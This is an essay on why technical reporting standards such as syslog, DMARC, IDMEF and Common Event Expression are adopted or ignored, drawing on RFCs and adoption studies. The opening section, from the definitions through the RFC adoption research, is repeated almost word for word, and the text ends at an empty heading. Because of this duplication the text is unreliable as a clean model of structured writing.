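# Why Some Technical Reporting Standards Spread and Others Are Ignored

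## What a reporting standard is and what its uptake means

A reporting standard is an agreed way for one party to tell another that something happened. For example, a server logs a disk failure, a laboratory sends a blood result to a ward, a researcher tells a software maker about a security flaw, or a doctor tells a regulator that a patient reacted badly to a drug. The sender writes and transmits the report, and the receiver collects reports and uses them. Some standards became so common that the people who depend on them hardly notice them. Others had official backing and years of committee work, but few senders adopted them. The usual explanations for the difference are senders' incentives, legal requirements, and simple design.

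### Four layers

A school's absence report has all the parts of a larger reporting scheme. The format is what a parent's message must contain (the child's name, the class, the date, the reason) and how it is arranged. The vocabulary is the list of permitted reasons, each defined so that "medical appointment" means the same thing to every parent and to the clerk who counts the forms at the end of term. The channel is the route the message takes, such as a phone line, an app or a slip of paper. The duty is the rule that parents must report absences. A duty normally comes with a reporting threshold, the severity an event must reach before a report is due. In this case, parents must report a missed morning but not a ten-minute late arrival.

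Real standards often cover only some of this. Syslog, the message format that servers and network equipment use for their logs, supplies a format and a channel but imposes no duties. The CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, mostly supplies vocabulary. A law can create a duty to report without specifying a format, in which case each sender invents its own.

When two standards have to work together, differences in format are usually much easier to reconcile than differences in vocabulary. Thaler (2017) notes in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, an Internet Architecture Board document, that software can often translate differences of syntax seamlessly, but differences of meaning "almost never". For example, an app can convert the date on a school absence form to the format the school's database uses. But if the form offers only "excused"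 and "unexcused", no app can work out later whether the child had measles or a dentist's appointment, because nobody wrote it down.

### Levels of uptake

People who call a standard "widely adopted" may mean that products implement it, that senders send reports with it, that receivers read those reports, or that somebody acts on them. A standard can do well on one of these levels and badly on the next. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, say a protocol (a set of rules by which machines exchange messages) can fail because no mainstream product supports it, because nobody switches it on in the products that do, or because nothing uses it once it is on. Every protocol starts out unsupported and unused, so they would wait five to ten years before calling one a failure.

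More American hospitals exchange patient data electronically than routinely use what they receive. In 2023, 92% sent data to outside organisations at least sometimes and 87% received it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to ‘routine’ use, ONC says*, which cites figures from ONC, the US government office for health information technology. Fewer, 78%, could bring outside data into their own records without retyping it. In ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024), 71% of hospitals reported routine access to the outside information their clinicians needed, but only 42% said clinicians routinely used it when treating patients. The 92% also overstates how widely hospitals share data, because it includes those that send records to only a few partners. Just 16% sent care summaries to most or all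 of the long-term care providers they dealt with. The hospitals reported their own practices, so actual use in treatment could differ noticeably from 42%.

DMARC is an email standard that lets the owner of an internet domain publish a policy for messages that carry the domain's name but fail authentication checks. The owner can also publish an address to which other mail systems send a summary of the messages they saw, usually once a day. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280.3 million active domains that found DMARC records on 15.9 million, under 6%. A study of 99,300 domains by Palisade, an email-security company, found a policy on about three in five, which mainly shows how much an uptake figure depends on which domains are counted. The Internet Society notes that over 20% of the domains with DMARC in the Palisade study gave no address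 for the summaries, so their owners had adopted the standard without its reporting function.

### The people who pay and the people who gain

When people install a standard but don't use it, the reason is often that one party does the work and another gets the benefit. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, studied software for people who work in groups ("computer-supported cooperative work"). His first example is the automatic meeting scheduler, which reads everyone's electronic calendar and picks a free slot. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the subordinates have to maintain calendars they would not otherwise keep, and mostly they don't bother. The program then treats all their time as free and books meetings that conflict with their other commitments.

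When a regulator receives no accident reports for a month, it looks as though no accidents happened, just as an empty calendar looks like a free afternoon. This makes under-reporting, the share of reportable events that nobody reports, hard for the recipient to detect.

Grudin doubts that ordering people to do the extra work is a good remedy. A company will rewrite job descriptions and retrain staff for a large computer system in which it has invested heavily, but not for every new application. He prefers to give every user some direct benefit, or else to minimise the extra work or reward people for it. His evidence is a handful of office products from the 1980s, and a regulator has powers that an office manager lacks, so his doubt about orders may not apply to law, though his diagnosis does seem to.

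### A toy model of joining

A standard also often becomes more useful as more people use it. Critical mass is the number of users beyond which adopting it is worthwhile for everyone else. A toy model illustrates this, using invented quantities and identical senders.

Suppose that the burden of switching to a new standard is 10 for each sender, counting software, retraining and changed habits. Using the standard brings a benefit of 2 even if nobody else does, say from tidier records, and each other user adds 1 through better tools and shared experience. With *n* others already using it, switching is worth 2 + *n* − 10, so a sender switches only once 8 others have. In a group of twenty, universal use would leave each sender 11 better off (2 + 19 − 10), but if nobody uses the standard yet, no sender will switch.

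Suppose a mandate, meaning a rule by a government, regulator or large buyer, imposes a penalty of 5 on senders who stay out. Joining then only has to be better than losing 5, rather than break even, so the threshold drops from 8 to 3. If there is no penalty but a simpler format cuts the switching cost from 10 to 3, the threshold drops to 1, so somebody still has to go first. With both the penalty and the simpler format, a sender joins even if nobody else has.

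That version is favourable because it assumes that senders gain from each other's presence, which is not true of much reporting. A hospital that files a report about a drug gains little from other hospitals' reports, while the regulator can see the pattern across them. We can represent this by setting the gain from each other user to zero and keeping everything else the same.

| | Senders gain from each other | Only the receiver gains from numbers |
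|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 10, no penalty | joins after 8 others | never joins |
| Penalty of 5 for staying out | joins after 3 others | never joins |
| Simpler format, switching costs 3 | joins after 1 other | never joins |
| Penalty and simpler format together | joins at once | joins at once |

The right-hand column has no critical mass because having more users doesn't make the standard more useful to the next sender. A penalty of 8 or a switching cost of 2 would be enough alone, but at the sizes considered here both remedies are needed. The penalty's effect also depends on enforcement. If inspectors fine one silent sender in ten 50, the expected penalty is about 5. If they catch only one in twenty, it falls to 2.5, and the left-hand threshold rises from 3 back to 6.

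### Why a group can stay with the worse standard

The toy senders are short-sighted because they count who has joined and ignore who might. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap forward-looking firms in an inferior one. They found that firms with identical preferences and complete information about each other do not get trapped, but they can when information is incomplete. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

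In the toy example, if the twenty senders decide in turn and each knows the others' costs, the last one gains 11 by joining nineteen users, so it joins. The nineteenth knows this and joins too, as does the eighteenth, and so on back to the first sender, who can safely adopt a standard that nobody uses yet. If the senders don't know each other's costs, the first one gains 11 if everyone follows but loses 8 if nobody does. It needs to think the chance that all will follow is better than 8 in 19, about 42%, and even then it would do better to let another sender try first. Everyone may therefore prefer the new standard and still wait. Farrell and Saloner also examine how far communication can solve this problem. It might help because a public commitment by a few large senders changes the odds for all the others.

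Farrell and Saloner's second paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), deals with the systems and habits already in place that a new standard must replace or work with. It shows that when the move has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. A laboratory that switches first to a new message format, for example, has to keep the old one running for every hospital that has not switched. Thaler adds that a long overlap makes the problem worse, since the old mechanism may keep spreading in the meantime.

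The 1986 paper also describes the opposite error, "excess momentum", in which newcomers rush to the new standard and strand users of the old one. So a successor that fails does not necessarily fail because of inertia. Sometimes the old standard was good enough, and leaving it would have had real drawbacks.

### Routes to a common standard

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several standards at once. The first and third routes tend to produce de facto standards, which count as standards because people use them. The second produces formal standards, which a recognised body has written and approved. A government that imposes one format is like a leader that can punish those who don't follow it.

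Formal approval of a standard is slow and doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols and publishes them in a numbered series of documents called RFCs. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that an RFC took an average of 1,170 days to get from first draft to publication in 2020, up from 469 in 2001. Deployment after publication is voluntary. Engineers outside the IETF also built many protocols that users adopted before a committee wrote the standard.

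### What the record of internet protocols suggests

RFC 5218, by Thaler and Aboba, is the best-known attempt to explain why some of these succeed. Its two main conditions are that the protocol fills a real need and that people can deploy it bit by bit. To meet the first, the benefits must exceed the costs for each organisation that has to change something, not just for the internet as a whole. To meet the second, early adopters must gain something while everyone else carries on as before. When rival proposals are about equal on both conditions, the one with freely available code and specifications tends to win. Thaler and Aboba judge that good technical design has "minimal impact on initial success compared with other factors".

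Their cases show this fairly clearly. WEP, the first security scheme for wireless networks, had a flawed design but spread anyway because there was no alternative and any network owner could turn it on alone. Multicast between networks, which sends one stream to many receivers without duplicating it, had an efficient design in many respects but failed because every router along the path had to support it, while the applications at the ends got most of the benefit. They think design starts to matter later, once a protocol has spread and has to cope with attackers and unforeseen uses.

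*A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (Mehdi Nikkhah and co-authors, 2017) comes closer to a test than eight case studies that two experts chose to illustrate their own conclusions. It analysed about 250 RFCs and found that protocols that call for internet-wide adoption fared worse. An earlier, preliminary analysis, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), found that backward compatibility was key for new versions of existing protocols. It mattered much less for new protocols, for which the most important factor was adding value to other protocols.

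McQuistin and colleagues reused the labels from that work, added data on authors and email discussions, and got results that broadly agree with RFC 5218. RFCs were more likely to be deployed when only the two ends of a connection had to change and when there was no incumbent to replace. Only 155 RFCs had the full set of features, though, so the finer patterns deserve little weight.

Longer RFCs, with more binding requirements per page, did slightly better, which seems to conflict with the view that simplicity helps standards spread. I doubt this counts against simple reporting formats, because a programmer reads a long specification once, whereas a reporting form takes the sender effort every time.

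## What a reporting standard is and what its uptake means

A reporting standard is an agreed way for one party to tell another that something happened. For example, a server logs a disk failure, a laboratory sends a blood result to a ward, a researcher tells a software maker about a security flaw, or a doctor tells a regulator that a patient reacted badly to a drug. The sender writes and transmits the report, and the receiver collects reports and uses them. Some standards became so common that the people who depend on them hardly notice them. Others had official backing and years of committee work, but few senders adopted them. The usual explanations for the difference are the senders' incentives, the force of law, and simple design.

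### Four layers

A school's system for reporting absences has all the parts of a larger reporting scheme. The format is what a parent's message must contain (the child's name and class, and the date and reason for the absence) and how it is arranged. The vocabulary is the list of permitted reasons and their definitions, so that "medical appointment" means the same thing to every parent and to the clerk who counts the forms. The channel is the route the message takes, such as a phone line, an app or a slip of paper. The duty is the rule that parents must report absences. A duty normally comes with a reporting threshold, the severity an event must reach before a report is due. Here, parents must report a missed morning but not a ten-minute late arrival.

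Real standards often cover only some of this. Syslog, the message format that servers and network equipment use for their logs, supplies a format and a channel but doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. The CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, is mostly vocabulary. A law can create a duty without specifying a format, so every sender invents one.

When two standards have to work together, differences in format are usually easier to reconcile than differences in vocabulary. Software can often translate differences of syntax seamlessly but differences of meaning "almost never", according to *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a document of the Internet Architecture Board, which gives the internet's engineers long-range technical direction. An app can put the date from a paper form into whatever order the school's database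 needs. But if the form offers only "excused" and "unexcused", no converter can work out later whether the child had measles or a dentist's appointment, because the form didn't record the reason.

### Levels of uptake

People who call a standard "widely adopted" may mean that products implement it, that senders send reports with it, that receivers read those reports, or that somebody acts on them. A standard can do well at one of these levels and badly at the next. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) list three ways for a protocol (a set of rules by which machines exchange messages) to fail: no mainstream product supports it, products support it but nobody switches it on, or it is switched on but nothing uses it. Because every protocol starts out without support or use, they would wait five to ten years before calling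 one a failure.

More American hospitals exchange patient data than routinely use it in treatment. In 2023, 92% sent patient data electronically to outside organisations at least sometimes, 87% received it, and 78% brought outside data into their own records without retyping it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to ‘routine’ use, ONC says*. These figures come from a data brief by the Office of the National Coordinator (ONC), the US government's health-technology office. In ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024), 71% of hospitals reported routine access to the outside information their clinicians needed, but only 42% said that clinicians routinely used it when treating patients. The 92% overstates how widely hospitals share data because it includes those that send records to only a few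 partners. Just 16% sent care summaries to most or all long-term care providers. The figures are also self-reported, so actual use at the bedside could differ substantially from the reported 42%.

DMARC is an email standard that lets the owner of an internet domain publish a policy for messages that carry the domain's name and fail authentication checks. The owner can also publish an address to which other mail systems will send summaries of the messages they received, usually once a day. Measured uptake depends heavily on which domains are counted. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280.3 million active domains that found DMARC records on 15.9 million, under 6%. A much smaller study of 99,300 domains by Palisade, an email-security company, found a policy on about three in five. The Internet Society notes that over 20% of the domains with DMARC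 in the Palisade study gave no address for the summaries, so their owners had adopted the standard without its reporting function.

### The people who pay and the people who gain

When people install a standard but don't use it, the reason is often that one party does the work and another gets the benefit. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, examined software for people who work together ("computer-supported cooperative work") and took the automatic meeting scheduler as his first example. The program reads everyone's electronic calendar and picks a free slot. This helps the manager who calls the meeting, but the subordinates have to maintain calendars they would not otherwise keep, and mostly they don't bother. The program then finds all their time open and books meetings that conflict with their other commitments.

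When a regulator receives no accident reports for a month, it looks as if no accidents happened. This makes under-reporting, the share of reportable events that nobody reports, very hard for the regulator to detect.

Grudin doubts that ordering people to do the extra work will solve the problem. A company will rewrite job descriptions and retrain staff for a large computer system in which it has invested heavily, but not for every application that comes along. He prefers to give everyone who uses the application some direct benefit, or else to minimise the extra work or reward people for it. His evidence is a handful of office products from the 1980s, and regulators have powers that office managers lack. His doubt about orders may therefore not apply to law, though his diagnosis of the problem does seem to.

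### A toy model of joining

A reporting standard often becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Critical mass is the number of users beyond which adopting the standard is worthwhile for everyone else. A toy model with invented quantities and identical senders illustrates this.

Suppose that switching to a new standard puts a burden of 10 units on a sender, counting software, retraining and lost habits. Using the standard brings a benefit of 2 units even if nobody else uses it, say from tidier records, and each other user adds 1 through better tools and shared experience. With *n* others already in, joining is worth 2 + *n* − 10, so a sender joins only once 8 others have. If nobody has joined yet, nobody will, even though universal use in a group of twenty would leave each sender 11 units better off (2 + 19 − 10).

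Suppose a mandate, meaning a rule by a government, regulator or large buyer, imposes a penalty of 5 on those who stay out. Joining then only has to be better than losing 5, so the threshold drops from 8 to 3. If there is no penalty but a simpler format means that switching costs 3 instead of 10, the threshold drops to 1, so somebody still has to go first. With both the penalty and the simpler format, a sender will join a standard that nobody else uses yet.

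That is the favourable version, in which senders gain from each other's presence. In much reporting they don't. When hospitals file reports about a drug, the regulator can see the pattern across them, but each hospital gets little from the others' reports. The model can represent this by setting the gain from each other user to zero and keeping everything else the same.

| | Senders gain from each other | Only the receiver gains from numbers |
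|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 10, no penalty | joins after 8 others | never joins |
| Penalty of 5 for staying out | joins after 3 others | never joins |
| Simpler format, switching costs 3 | joins after 1 other | never joins |
| Penalty and simpler format together | joins at once | joins at once |

The right-hand column has no critical mass, because the next sender gains nothing from other people's use of the standard. Either remedy could work alone if it were strong enough (a penalty of 8 or a switching cost of 2), but at these sizes both are needed. The effect of a penalty also depends on how often it is enforced. If inspectors fine one silent sender in ten, a fine of 50 amounts to an expected penalty of about 5. If they fine only one in twenty, the expected penalty is 2.5, and the left-hand threshold rises from 3 back to 6.

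### Why a group can stay with the worse standard

The toy senders count who has joined and ignore who might join later. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when firms think ahead. They found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped, but that firms with incomplete information can. They called this "excess inertia".

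Suppose the twenty senders decide in turn, each knowing the others' costs. The last one, seeing nineteen users, gains 11 by joining and so joins. The nineteenth can predict this, as can the eighteenth, and the same reasoning extends back to the first sender, who can safely adopt a standard that nobody uses yet. If the senders don't know each other's costs, the first gains 11 if everyone follows but loses 8 if nobody does. To expect a gain, it must put the chance that all will follow above 8 in 19, about 42%, and even then it would do better to let another sender go first. Everyone may therefore prefer the new standard and still wait. Farrell and Saloner also examine how far communication can solve this problem. It might help because a public commitment by a few large senders would make adoption less risky for the others.

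A new standard must replace or work with the installed base, the systems and habits already in place. Farrell and Saloner (1986) show in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that when the move to a new standard has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. A laboratory that switches first to a new message format has to keep the old one running for every hospital that has not switched. Thaler adds that a long overlap makes things worse, since the old mechanism may keep spreading in the meantime.

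The 1986 paper also describes the opposite error, "excess momentum", in which the move to a new standard strands the users of the old one. So a new standard may fail for reasons other than inertia. Sometimes the old standard was good enough, and switching would have been a real burden.

### Routes to a common standard

In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) distinguish four ways to achieve compatibility: decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several standards at once. Decentralised adoption and following a leader tend to produce de facto standards, which are standards because people use them. Negotiation produces formal standards, which a recognised body has written and approved. A government that imposes one format resembles a leader that can punish those who don't use it.

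Formal approval of a standard is slow and does not guarantee its use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols and publishes them in a numbered series, the RFCs. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Once an RFC is published, deployment is voluntary. Many successful protocols were built by engineers outside the IETF and adopted by users before a committee wrote the standard.

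### What the record of internet protocols suggests

RFC 5218, by Thaler and Aboba, tries to explain why some protocols succeed. Its two main conditions are that the protocol fills a real need and that people can deploy it gradually. To meet the first, the benefits must exceed the costs for each organisation that has to change something, not just for the internet as a whole. To meet the second, early adopters must gain something while everyone else carries on as before. When rival proposals meet both conditions about equally well, those with freely available code and specifications tend to win. They judge that good technical design has "minimal impact on initial success compared with other factors".

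One of their cases is WEP, an early security scheme for wireless networks, which spread despite its flawed design because there was no alternative and any network owner could turn it on alone. Another is multicast between networks, which sends one stream to many receivers without duplicating it. It failed even though its design was efficient in many respects, because every router along the path had to support it while the applications at the ends got most of the benefit. They think design starts to matter later, once a protocol has spread and has to cope with attackers and unforeseen uses.

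Two experts chose the eight case studies to illustrate their own conclusions, so the cases don't test those conclusions. Mehdi Nikkhah and co-authors came closer to a test in *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017), which analysed about 250 RFCs. They found that protocols that call for internet-wide adoption fared worse. In an earlier, preliminary analysis, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (2015), Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin found that backward compatibility was key for new versions of existing protocols but not for new protocols, where adding value to other protocols mattered most.

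McQuistin and colleagues reused the labels from that work and added data on authors and email discussions. Their results broadly agreed with RFC 5218. Deployment was more likely when only the two ends of a connection had to change and when there was no incumbent to displace. Only 155 RFCs had the full set of features, so the finer patterns deserve little weight.

One of those patterns is that longer RFCs, with more binding requirements per page, did slightly better, which seems to contradict the view that simplicity helps. This is probably weak evidence against simple reporting formats, because a programmer reads a specification once, whereas a reporting form takes the sender effort every time. Thaler and Aboba list simplicity among the virtues of good design, which hardly matter at first, but they also advise designers to remove complexity wherever that makes deployment easier. On that reading,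 simplicity helps mainly when it reduces the work of whoever has to act.

The main questions about any reporting standard are who bears the burden, who benefits, what compels the sender to report, and how much effort the smallest valid report takes. The smallest valid report is the least a sender can write that the receiver has to accept. It is easy to overlook because official descriptions usually focus on the fullest report a standard allows. For a school absence, it is a name, a date and one ticked box, which takes perhaps a minute. If the school also starts to demand a doctor's letter, the smallest valid report takes a parent half a day, and parents will report fewer colds.

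## The syslog log message: wide use before any written specification

Any text sent to the right network port of a machine that an administrator watches is a valid syslog report. Programs used syslog for about twenty years before anyone published a description of the format. Engineers later designed more careful schemes to tighten or replace it, but these have mostly struggled to find users.

### A log for a mail program

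Eric Allman wrote syslog at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1980, while working on the software that routed the university's email. *Lessons Learned From Sendmail* (Allman, 2019) traces syslog to delivermail, the forerunner of his mail server Sendmail. His top priority for Sendmail was reliable delivery, because a professor whose grant proposal went missing would be furious. Delivermail logged the sender, recipient, size and status of each message, so the log was useful to Allman even if no other program used it. *Mailer History* (Allman, 2024) adds that he made the logging program generic so that other services could use it.

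Other services took a few years to adopt syslog. Reed (2018), in *syslog*, a post to a Unix history mailing list, went through the old Berkeley releases. The earliest manual page is dated 31 December 1979. In the test release 4.1c, he found no program outside Sendmail's own code that used syslog, and the receiving program listened on port 2222, with the remark "for no good reason" beside the number. Syslog became an official part of the system in 4.2BSD (1983). By 4.3BSD (1986), the programs for printing, remote login, shutdown and name lookup all logged through it. The command that sets the clock also logged who had changed the time, which took one extra line of code. Farrow (2017), in *Interview with Eric Allman*, gives 1981 as the year syslog entered BSD. Reed found manual pages from February 1981, but not the code.

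Other makers of operating systems copied syslog, and manufacturers built it into network equipment. Lonvick (2001) points out in *The BSD syslog Protocol* that a printer, router or switch may have no disk, so sending its messages elsewhere may be the only way to keep them. Administrators with many machines also didn't have time to log in to each one and read its files. In both cases, unlike with Grudin's meeting scheduler, the person who turned on the sending also read the messages or worked near someone who did. An administrator could also start with one router and benefit the same day, whatever anyone else was using.

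### One message taken apart

Suppose that a mail server runs out of disk space at 2.14 in the morning. In the traditional format, its message might look like this:

```
<19>Oct 13 02:14:07 mailhost sendmail[412]: queue disk full, cannot accept mail
```

The number in angle brackets is the priority, which combines two codes. The facility, from 0 to 23, identifies the part of the system that produced the message, and 2 means mail. The severity runs from 0 (the system is unusable) to 7 (details for debugging), and 3 means an error. The sender multiplies the facility by 8 and adds the severity, so 2 × 8 + 3 = 19. The receiver recovers both codes by dividing 19 by 8, which gives 2 with a remainder of 3. Because there are exactly eight severities, no two pairs of codes give the same number. The highest possible priority is 23 × 8 + 7 = 191.

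A receiver can therefore sort messages without understanding the text. It can put mail messages in one file, copy every kernel error to a second machine, and page somebody when the severity is 2 or lower. But the list of facilities is outdated. It has codes for the line printer, network news and UUCP, an old system for copying files between Unix machines, but none for web servers. Newer programs share eight "local use" codes, which each site defines. Lonvick also found operating systems that used four different facility codes for what looked like the same security messages.

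The rest of the message is less strict. The timestamp has no year and no time zone, and some administrators run a script on their archives to add the year. The machine's name, without its domain, follows the timestamp, then the program's name and usually a process number in square brackets. The remainder is free text, and the whole message may not exceed 1,024 bytes.

A sender can leave out nearly all of this. Under Lonvick's rule, a receiver must treat anything that arrives on UDP port 514 as a syslog message. (UDP sends single packets over the internet without checking that they arrive.) One of his examples of a valid message is just the words "Use the BFG!", with no priority, time or sender. If a relay, a machine that passes messages on, receives this, it must add the default priority of 13 (user-level facility 1, severity 5, so 1 × 8 + 5), the time on its own clock and, if it can, the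 address the packet came from.

The receiver never confirms that a message arrived, so a device can begin sending before anyone has set up a receiver. Lonvick says that this lack of coordination "greatly aided" syslog's acceptance, but he also describes the protocol's drawbacks. Packets get lost when the network is busy, which is often when something is going wrong. Messages can arrive out of order, so that a program seems to stop before it started. An attacker can also forge messages, for example to report that a program is running again after killing it.

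Reliable delivery would have its own risks, though. Gerhards (2009) explains in *The Syslog Protocol* that the logging program on Unix systems often runs as a high-priority process, so if it had to wait for a receiver that had stopped responding, the whole computer could freeze. On a failing network, a single small packet is also more likely to get through than a message split into several parts. Syslog loses some reports, but it can hardly ever harm the machine it runs on, which matters a great deal to the people who decide whether to switch it on.

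### Writing the format down afterwards

An early effort to standardise the message, the Universal Logging Protocol, got as far as an IETF meeting in 1997. In 2001, RFC 3164, written by Lonvick, an engineer at Cisco, took the more modest approach of describing how existing systems behaved. The IETF published it as "Informational", a status that imposes no obligations. Lonvick closed by saying that simplicity had been of "tremendous value" to syslog's acceptance and warning that making syslog less simple might reduce that value.

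Rainer Gerhards, who develops the open-source logging program rsyslog, complains in *syslog parsing in rsyslog* (2008) that nobody can comply with RFC 3164 because it sets no requirements. Yet marketing departments advertise compliance with it, he writes, and engineers accuse each other's products of violating it. He doesn't blame Lonvick, the RFC's author, whose task was to describe existing syslog messages, which had no common format.

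Gerhards then wrote the formal standard, RFC 5424, which the IETF published in March 2009. He and his colleagues compared existing implementations and found that they agreed on only one thing, the number in angle brackets at the start. Here is the full-disk message in his format:

```
<19>1 2026-10-13T02:14:07.120+01:00 mailhost.example.com sendmail 412 QFULL [disk@32473 mount="/var/spool" free="0"] queue disk full, cannot accept mail
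```

The priority is the same, which lets older receivers at least file the message in the right place. A version number follows it. The time now has a year, fractions of a second and an offset from universal time, and the machine's name includes its domain. The program, process number and message type have separate fields, each of which the sender can fill with a hyphen if it has nothing to put there. The part in square brackets is new. It holds named values that a program can read without interpreting a sentence, and any company can invent its own names if it adds its registered number after the @ sign. (32473 is a number set aside for examples.)

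The syslog specification fixes where field names go and how to punctuate them, but mostly not what the names should be. One vendor can call the free space "free" and another "bytesLeft", so a receiver still needs a translation table to compare them. Gerhards also advises against assuming that "critical" means the same thing in messages from two senders, because severity is subjective.

RFC 5424 also requires compliant products to support an encrypted connection, though they may still offer UDP. This is a small burden for a server, but the maker of a cheap network switch has more code and certificates to manage, while most of the benefit goes to whoever analyses the logs later. A vendor whose customers already receive its messages has little reason to change them.

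The limited evidence suggests that most senders still use the old format. The developers of syslog-ng, another widely used open-source logging program, write that the "overwhelming majority" of syslog users are still on it, though their post is some years old. In *What is syslog?*, an article for the logging company NXLog, Audzeyeu (2026) writes that most security data still travels as syslog at some point, and presents support for both formats as a selling point. Administrators who use the security product documented in HelpSystems' *Syslog Header Specifications* have to choose one of the two formats for most of the messages they send. All of this evidence comes from firms and projects that make logging software, and nobody seems to have published a measured share for either format. Still, it would be odd for every vendor to keep maintaining the old format if few devices sent it. In terms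 of the levels of uptake from the previous section, RFC 5424 is widely implemented, but far fewer devices send it.

### Reliable delivery over BEEP

The IETF had already tried to solve the problem of lost messages. In November 2001, three months after Lonvick's description appeared, *Reliable Delivery for syslog* (New and Rose, 2001) proposed sending log messages over BEEP, a general framework for connections between programs. It defined a "raw" mode, which carried old-style messages unchanged, and a "cooked" mode, which split each message into labelled XML fields and had the receiver accept or reject it.

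The sample session for the raw mode uses twelve messages, two of which contain log lines, to report a heating emergency. The two machines exchange greetings, the device requests a channel, and the collector agrees and signals that it is ready. The device sends its lines and signals that it has finished, and then the machines close the channel and, separately, the session. The overhead in bytes was small, about thirty per log entry once the connection was open. The larger burden was on programmers, who needed a BEEP library at both ends where one line of code and a single packet had been enough.

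New and Rose wrote that arguing for or against reliable delivery was beyond their scope, so they designed the mechanism without showing who needed it. Few people took it up. Gerhards wrote in 2008 that the standard had virtually no implementations and that he would call it a failure, even though his own program supported it. rsyslog's page on the standard, *RFC 3195*, says that it never gained importance in practice and that servers are hard to find. New, Rose and Lear drafted a revision, *Reliable Delivery for syslog* (2007), but it expired. In a reply on the working group's mailing list, *Syslog message to Remote Rerver*, Gerhards (2013) wrote that because the standard had no notable implementation, nobody updated it to match RFC 5424.

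To lose fewer messages, many administrators sent ordinary syslog lines over plain TCP, a standard internet protocol that resends lost packets. The IETF's steering group recommends against this because it has no strong security, and the syslog-ng developers admit that incompatible versions exist. But it already worked with the tools people had, and in 2013 Gerhards called it an industry standard, though he strongly discouraged using it in new systems.

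### IDMEF, a format for intrusion alerts

Other groups tried to standardize the content of the message. Intrusion detection systems watch networks and computers for signs of attack, and in the late 1990s each product reported its alerts in its own way. An IETF working group, with participants from Boeing, Cisco, Nokia, MIT and elsewhere, spent almost ten years on a common format, the Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format, and chose XML for it in February 2000. In the resulting specification, *The Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF)*, Debar, Curry and Feinstein (2007) explain that XML tools were widely available and should make adoption easier and, they hoped, faster. By then the working group had closed without approving the format as a standard. The IETF published the specification, which is well over a hundred pages long, as an experiment and noted that it was not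 a candidate for any level of internet standard.

Some tools did adopt IDMEF, including the open-source sensors Snort, Suricata and OSSEC, and Prelude, a system that collects alerts. In 2015 some of the people who had written the specification and some who had implemented it formed a consortium to promote it. After two years of testing, they decided that it needed to be completely rethought. According to the history published by their successor project, IDMEFv2, the format had so many classes that it took a long time to learn, and every tool needed a special library to handle the messages. It was also tied to XML, and its transport protocol relied on BEEP, which had "never really been deployed", so IDMEF had the same problem as New and Rose's protocol.

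The consortium also found that many fields had no fixed list of permitted values. A programmer could spend weeks learning which information belonged in which field and still have to invent the values, which undermines the purpose of a common format. The second version has fewer than ten classes and uses JSON, a simpler text format, over ordinary web connections. Its designers write in IDMEFv2's *Standardization principles* that they want compromise and simplicity for the sake of wide adoption. The list of faults comes from the format's own supporters, which makes it more credible than a competitor's would be.

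### Common Event Expression

In 2007 MITRE, the non-profit that also runs the CVE list, set out to standardise how all computer events are described. MITRE's *Common Event Expression Architecture Overview* (2011) divides the task into four parts: a dictionary of field names and event categories, a syntax, a transport, and recommendations about which events to log. For instance, a program that recorded a successful database login would put the user's name in a field called *acct.name* and tag the event *login*, *success* and *db*. RFC 5424 mostly lacked such a shared vocabulary.

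MITRE's designers knew that XML-only formats such as IDMEF had had limited success, so they planned to support several syntaxes and to work with existing syslog. But they also wanted the standard to represent every event and field while staying easy to implement, and those goals conflict. They put off working out the details of their programme to encourage vendor adoption until the specifications were final.

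The specifications never became final. MITRE released a test version in February 2012 and a revised one that August. Red Hat and the makers of rsyslog and syslog-ng started a project called Lumberjack to put the ideas into practice. Then the US government body that paid for the work withdrew its funding. In a notice now at the top of its *News and Events* (2012) page, MITRE cites the sponsor's "changing priorities" and offers to hand everything over to any group willing to continue.

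MITRE stopped because it lost funding, but I doubt that is the whole reason the format died. MITRE's *Archive* of former projects, last updated in 2018, lists several that other organizations took over. The Center for Internet Security took a language for checking computers' configuration, and the standards body OASIS took one for describing cyber threats. The archive lists Common Event Expression as retired. Cisco, Microsoft, McAfee and the log-management firm ArcSight had all taken part, but none of them seems to have wanted it enough to pay for it. In 2012 MITRE quoted a trade journalist who had written that the industry ought to be much more engaged. Evan (2016), a subscriber to a logging mailing list, was still asking whether anybody had taken over the job of agreeing on field names.

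### What free text costs the receiver

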